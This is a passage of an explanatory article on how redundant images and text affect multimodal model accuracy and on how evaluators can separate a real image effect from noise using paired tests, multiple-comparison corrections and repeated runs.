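Copying out the picture's contents before answering helped the three models that did badly with the picture and hurt the two that already scored near the top. Pixtral scored almost nothing even when given the original text, and its answers there were very short, so the instruction to copy may have helped mainly by getting it to write more. GPT-5.2 had little room to improve, and copying could introduce errors such as a wrong number, but the scores don't show what went wrong.

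The benefit of redundancy therefore isn't limited to images. Repeating content in a second form gives a model another way to understand the content when it handles the first form poorly, but can interfere when it handles the first form well.

Small changes in presentation also affect these results. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) tested 15 models on the same content as text, as an image and as a mix of both, and found that their consistency varied widely even when they read the words correctly. Text colour, resolution and the number of image tokens affected performance, but the font didn't. Sun and colleagues, however, found that the font could change accuracy by up to 38 points, with handwriting the worst. They attribute the disagreement to the different measures, since they measured accuracy and the earlier study measured consistency. Whether a redundant image hurts a model might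 therefore depend on the font.

### Are the text and the picture merged badly?

Wang and colleagues argue that the models in *Compose and Fuse* can recognise facts and reason, but fail when they have to do both at once or combine several sources. They tested this on three of their four models, leaving out Phi-4, in a condition where only one of the three forms contains the fact that decides the answer and the other two contain irrelevant facts. Across all four models, accuracy in this condition averaged 70.3%, compared with 94.5% when all the facts were in text.

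In one test, a two-step prompt had the model list every fact it found in the text, the picture and the recording, and then reason from its list. The models recognised the facts almost perfectly, and accuracy rose substantially for all three. This resembles Sun and colleagues' condition in which the model works from its own copy, which restored the performance of InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, because the model reasons from text in both cases.

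The other test changed how the models combine their inputs. A language model processes its input in layers, and in each layer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use these weights to identify with perfect accuracy whether a fact had come as text, picture or sound. In Qwen, most of this signal was in the first four layers, which suggested that the model merges its inputs there.

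They then changed the attention temperature, the number the model divides its raw attention scores by before turning them into weights that add up to 1. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. For example, if two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12% at the normal temperature of 1, but 75% and 25% at 1.8. Raising the temperature in the first four layers improved accuracy significantly, while raising it in the middle or late layers had little effect.

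Both tests are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a pattern in the scores, but neither used questions where the picture repeats the text. The irrelevant facts in the tests make it harder to sort out what matters. When the picture is redundant, spreading attention evenly might help less, or even hurt, a model like Baichuan that already gives the picture too much influence. To show that bad merging causes the losses on redundant questions, Wang and colleagues would need to make the same changes on those questions, with Phi-4 included.

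### How much weight should a redundant picture get?

Research on human perception has a formula for combining two sources of information about the same thing, such as seeing and touching an object to judge its size. Each source, or cue, gives an estimate with some error. If σ² is the variance of a cue's error, the best weight for cue i is

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

A more reliable cue has a smaller variance and gets a larger weight. Suppose a text gives an estimate with variance 1 and a picture gives one with variance 4. The weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the text and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for the picture. The combined estimate has variance 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the text's variance of 1, so even a poor redundant cue helps a little when the weights are right.

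The picture hurts if the model gives it the wrong weight. If a model weights the text and the picture equally, the variance is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from the text alone. In general, the picture helps as long as its weight is positive and less than twice the ideal weight, which here means less than 0.4. So the same picture can help a model that gives it a weight of 0.2 and hurt one that gives it 0.5, even if both read it equally well. Two models may also give the picture the same weight, and it may hurt only the one that reads it less accurately.

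The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and that the answer is a quantity on a scale, so it is only an analogy for multiple-choice questions. It still matches the results for Baichuan and Phi-4, whose answers depended considerably on pictures and recordings that the models handled badly.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, measured how closely six vision-language models follow the rule. They made the text and the image disagree and checked which one the answers followed as the cues became more or less reliable. Except for cues that a model ignored altogether, more reliable cues got more weight. But the weights changed at only 11% to 82% of the ideal rate. If a blurred image should lose 30 points of weight, it would lose about 3 in a model at the low end and about 25 in one at the high end. Many answers copied the text.

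Baichuan doesn't even weight the two cues in the right order, since it followed the picture more often than the text but reasoned better from text. Xie and Alanwar's results make a mismatch between weight and reliability a plausible general cause. However, they measured the mismatch when the cues conflict, and none of these studies directly changed the weight a model gives each cue and then measured how a redundant image affected its accuracy.

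### Training can remove a redundant cue altogether

A model may also ignore a redundant cue entirely. Xie and Alanwar found this in robot-control models that take in camera images and a written instruction. In some training scenes, the arrangement of the objects already identifies the task, so the instruction is redundant. In others, only the instruction identifies it.

They then swapped the instruction for a different one. One kind of robot model carried out the new instruction on 97% of trials in scenes where only the instruction identified the task, but on 0% in scenes where the layout identified it. A single model trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%, so it had learned to follow instructions but still did not follow them where the layout had made them unnecessary in training.

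Another kind of robot model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction on 28% of the same trials and completed neither task on 42%. It still gave the redundant cue enough weight to cause failures when the cues conflicted. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to how developers trained the two kinds of model. Their explanation is reasonable, but the models they compared may also differ in other ways.

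They also tested the opposite case, a redundant picture. During further training, they put a visual tag identifying the task into every camera frame, and the model never learned to use it because the instruction already identified the task. This result comes from changing the training data directly, and it agrees with the argument about training loss, that a model doesn't learn to use a cue that doesn't reduce its error. A model with that history would neither gain nor lose from a redundant image. A model whose training often made the picture decisive could still attend to a redundant image, and so be helped or hurt by it.

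## How can an evaluator tell a real image effect from noise?

Scores with and without an image can differ because the image matters, because the two sets of items differ, or because of chance. Running the same items under both conditions rules out the second cause. A statistical test on those items then shows how easily chance could have produced the remaining difference.

### Problems with figures against problems without

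A higher score on benchmark items with pictures than on items without them doesn't show that the pictures helped if the two groups contain different problems. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) compared two such groups of mathematics olympiad problems, with no problem appearing in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85.1% of the problems with figures and 76.7% of those without. The 8.4-point gap is too large to be luck, but the problems with figures, about a fifth of the total, may be easier.

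The text-only models in the same test suggest that they are. These models received a written description in place of each figure, yet Grok-3 still scored 34.4% on the problems with figures and 27.0% on those without, a gap of 7.4 points that is nearly as large as Gemini's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.3 points higher on the problems with figures, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.7 points lower.

In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. Their benchmark has 1,747 multiple-choice problems from the Kangaroo contest for schoolchildren. Every model that beat random guessing, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on the problems without figures. In results from over 68,000 students on 114 of the problems, the students did better on the ones with figures. So the figure problems weren't harder for everyone, which makes this stronger evidence than MathNet's.

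Comparing problems with and without figures still doesn't isolate the figure's effect. Geometry and logic, the topics on which the models were weakest, make up 85% of the problems with figures but only 38% of those without. Problems that are easy for children can also be hard for models for reasons unrelated to the figure. And the models received every problem both as text and as a picture of the question and its answer options, so even the "text-only" problems came with an image.

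Taken at face value, MathNet shows that figures help models, while M3Kang shows that they hurt. Running either benchmark's figure problems again without the figures could test this.

### What pairing does to the uncertainty

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool, so a score is uncertain partly because another sample might have been easier or harder. When both conditions use the same questions, their difficulty affects both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference.

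On the "what" questions in OmniCompass, the video benchmark that replaces part of a text description with a reference image, GPT-6 Astra scored 69.4% with the text version and 65.6% with the image version. If these scores came from two separate sets of 820 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 points, and chance would produce a gap of 3.8 points or more about 10% of the time. Because both versions use the same questions, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the probability of a gap this large by chance falls below 1%.

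### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the usual way to calculate that probability when each answer is either right or wrong. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the items by whether the model got them right under both conditions, neither, or only one.
2. Set aside the items with the same result both times, since they don't favour either condition.
3. Check how evenly the remaining items split. If the image made no difference, each of them would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss.

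The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if each changed item were a fair coin toss. An approximate test uses the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b is the number of items right only in one condition and c the number right only in the other. The statistic is larger for more lopsided splits. When fewer than 25 items changed, researchers normally calculate the probability exactly, as *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does for robot trials.

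Liu and colleagues don't report p-values for the change from text to image in OmniCompass, but we can calculate them from their scores. GPT-6 Astra got 69.4% of the "what" questions right with the text and 65.6% with the image, including 59.4% that it got right with both. So it got 10.0% right only with the text and 6.2% right only with the image. If all 820 questions count, switching to the image lost 82 correct answers and gained 51. The formula gives (82 − 51 − 1)² / (82 + 51) = 6.8, for a p-value of about 0.009.

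The next table shows the same calculation for three more models. The change is the image version's score minus the text version's, and the 95% interval is the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well.

| Model | Right only with text | Right only with image | Change in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 43 | −0.1 (−2.4 to +2.1) | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 61 | +3.3 (+1.0 to +5.6) | 0.008 |
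| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 51 | −3.8 (−6.5 to −1.0) | 0.009 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81 | 36 | −5.5 (−8.0 to −2.9) | 0.00005 |

Only Kimi K3's counts come directly from the paper, which includes 808 of the 820 pairs for that model. The paper doesn't give totals for the other three models, but each has at least 689 pairs, because that many were included for all ten models in a detailed comparison. With 689 pairs, the p-values would be about 0.015 for Gemini, 0.018 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.0002 for LLaVA.

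A large p-value doesn't show that the image has no effect. *VeriContest* (2026), a programming benchmark, makes this point about two leading models whose scores the same test could not tell apart. Kimi K3's interval is more informative than its p-value of 1.0 because it rules out a change of five points but not one of two.

### Testing many models at once

OmniCompass reports 36 models on three tasks, which makes 108 comparisons. If the reference image had no effect on any of them, about five would still have a p-value below 0.05, so someone who scans the results for the biggest changes will find a few that look real. A p-value of 0.009 is therefore less convincing when it is picked from these results than when it comes from a single test.

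The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 108, or about 0.0005. Neither GPT-6 Astra's loss nor Gemini's gain is significant at that threshold, whether 689 or 820 pairs count. They would also not be significant if the evaluator had planned to test only the "what" questions, where 36 tests give a threshold of 0.0014. Of the 36 models, only LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B has a significant change on those questions at the 0.0005 threshold. The "when" and "where" tasks are scored by overlap rather than as right or wrong, so they need a paired test other than McNemar's.

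The claim that the image helps Gemini and hurts GPT-6 Astra compares two models, so the difference between their changes needs its own test. The changes are 7.1 points apart, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.0001 if the two errors are independent. That is much stronger evidence than either change alone. But 36 models form 630 pairs, so an evaluator who picked these two because they moved in opposite directions should use a threshold of about 0.00008, which the result narrowly misses. The errors are probably related because the models answered the same questions, and an evaluator with the answers to each question could account for that.

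Corrections like this change published conclusions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correcting for all of them, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

A result can also be significant for a whole benchmark but for none of its parts. *The Cost of Language* (2026) tested a technique called centroid erasure on vision-language models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the combined result over six tasks had p = 0.025, but no single task passed the Bonferroni-corrected threshold. Two other models gained 10.4 and 7.7 points on one task each, and those gains did pass, as did losses of 9.8 to 20.5 points elsewhere. Bonferroni's correction is strict, particularly when the tests share the same questions, so a non-significant result in such a study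 often means the data are inconclusive.

### Small groups of items

On OmniCompass's 31 "what" pairs with a picture of an action, LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B lost 19.4 points, a net six questions. If only six answers changed, all for the worse, the exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. If eight got worse and two got better, the net loss is the same but p is 0.11. So even the largest change in the group is weak evidence, and there are 120 such figures to pick from, across ten models, four kinds of image and three tasks.

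Eight of the ten models did worse on these 31 questions with the image, but that agreement doesn't make up for the small number of questions when the aim is to learn about action pictures in general. All ten models answered the same questions, so a handful of unclear pictures could have lowered most of their scores.

The usual formulas for error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem, also become unreliable at this size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the formulas work for benchmarks with thousands of items but not for those with fewer than a few hundred.

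### Running the test more than once

A model's answers can vary between runs even at a sampling temperature of 0, which evaluators often use to make answers repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding model on the same tasks at temperature 0, with identical conditions for the first attempt, and 113 of 980 results (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. One cause is that servers process requests in batches. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, and the same response every time after it removed the effect of batching.

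Multiple-choice answers probably vary less between runs than results on long coding tasks. Still, some of GPT-6 Astra's 133 changed answers may have nothing to do with the image, so attributing all of them to the image could overstate how many answers it changed. Random variation should push about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so it tends to hide a real effect and rarely creates a false one. McNemar's test therefore remains valid with a single run of each version.

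Repeating each condition reduces the effect of noise between runs, which is often small. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, ran each model three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points. If a model answers without writing out its reasoning, an evaluator can avoid the repeats by scoring each question by the probability that the model gives to the correct option, as Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* suggests.

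But more runs don't make up for too few items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks it measured. It warns against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because each run used the same items and the choice of items is the larger source of uncertainty.

With three runs, a question's score can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so McNemar's test no longer fits. Evaluators can use a paired bootstrap instead. A program draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping each question's results under both conditions together, then recalculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *Which Source Wins?* (2026), a study of how models weigh text against images, uses 10,000 draws. The method also works for the overlap scores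 in the "when" and "where" tasks.

The program should draw related questions as a whole group. HallusionBench has 951 questions about 346 images, so a model that misreads one image can get several questions wrong. *Lngram v2* (2026) therefore draws images instead of questions. In OmniCompass, each video has one question per task, so grouping matters only when an evaluator pools the three tasks.

Readers also need to know whether an error bar shows a standard error or a 95% interval. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so confusing the two doubles or halves the apparent uncertainty. Wen and colleagues label the ±1.0 on Gemini's overall MathNet score as a standard error, but with 6,400 problems the standard error is about 0.5, so the figure must be a 95% interval. Many papers give neither. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard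 errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

### A design for measuring an image effect

These points lead to a fairly small experiment:

1. Use two wordings of each question, one that describes the target in full and one that leaves it open. Run both with and without the reference image, on the same items. The four scores also show how much of the gain the model could get from either source, as in the test of Gemini 3 Flash with written plans.
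2. Keep each wording identical with and without the image. OmniCompass's phrase "the player in the reference image" makes no sense when the image is missing, while "the player" works both times.
3. State how the image was removed and whether the prompt mentions it, because both choices can change the score. An extra run with an unrelated image shows whether any picture at all changes the answers.
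4. Give the chance level for each task, and the share of questions that the model declined to answer.
5. Choose the models, the tasks and the smallest effect that matters before running anything, and report each task separately.
6. Run every condition at least three times and publish the result for every item, so that others can repeat the paired tests.

The number of items an evaluator needs depends on the smallest effect that matters. If 16% of answers change between conditions, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, about 800 items give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect in a single planned test. Detecting a two-point effect takes about 3,200 items. Detecting a four-point effect takes about 1,900 items if it is one of 108 tests, so planning fewer tests reduces the number of items needed.

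The evaluator then considers the image's contribution under both wordings together. A contribution counts as "none" if its whole 95% interval lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as two points either way.

| Image contribution with the full description | With the short question | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gain | The image identifies the target, and the description makes it redundant. |
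| Gain | Gain | The image adds something that the description leaves out, or the model handles pictures better than words. |
| Loss | Gain | The model can use the image, but it interferes when the text is already complete. |
| None | None | The question doesn't depend on the target, or the model doesn't use the image. |
| Loss | Loss | The image misleads or distracts the model. |
| Gain | None or loss | The model needs the description to make sense of the image, or the result is a fluke worth repeating. |

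When both contributions are "none", the score on the short question without the image helps separate the two explanations. If it is as high as the score with the full description, the items don't need a target. If it is near chance, the model probably isn't using the image, and swapping in a picture of a different target would confirm this.

If an interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the result is unclear and belongs in none of these rows. With a margin of two points, Kimi K3's result is unclear because its interval runs from −2.4 to +2.1, even though its two scores are almost identical. Showing that the change is smaller than two points would take about 1,200 pairs instead of 808.
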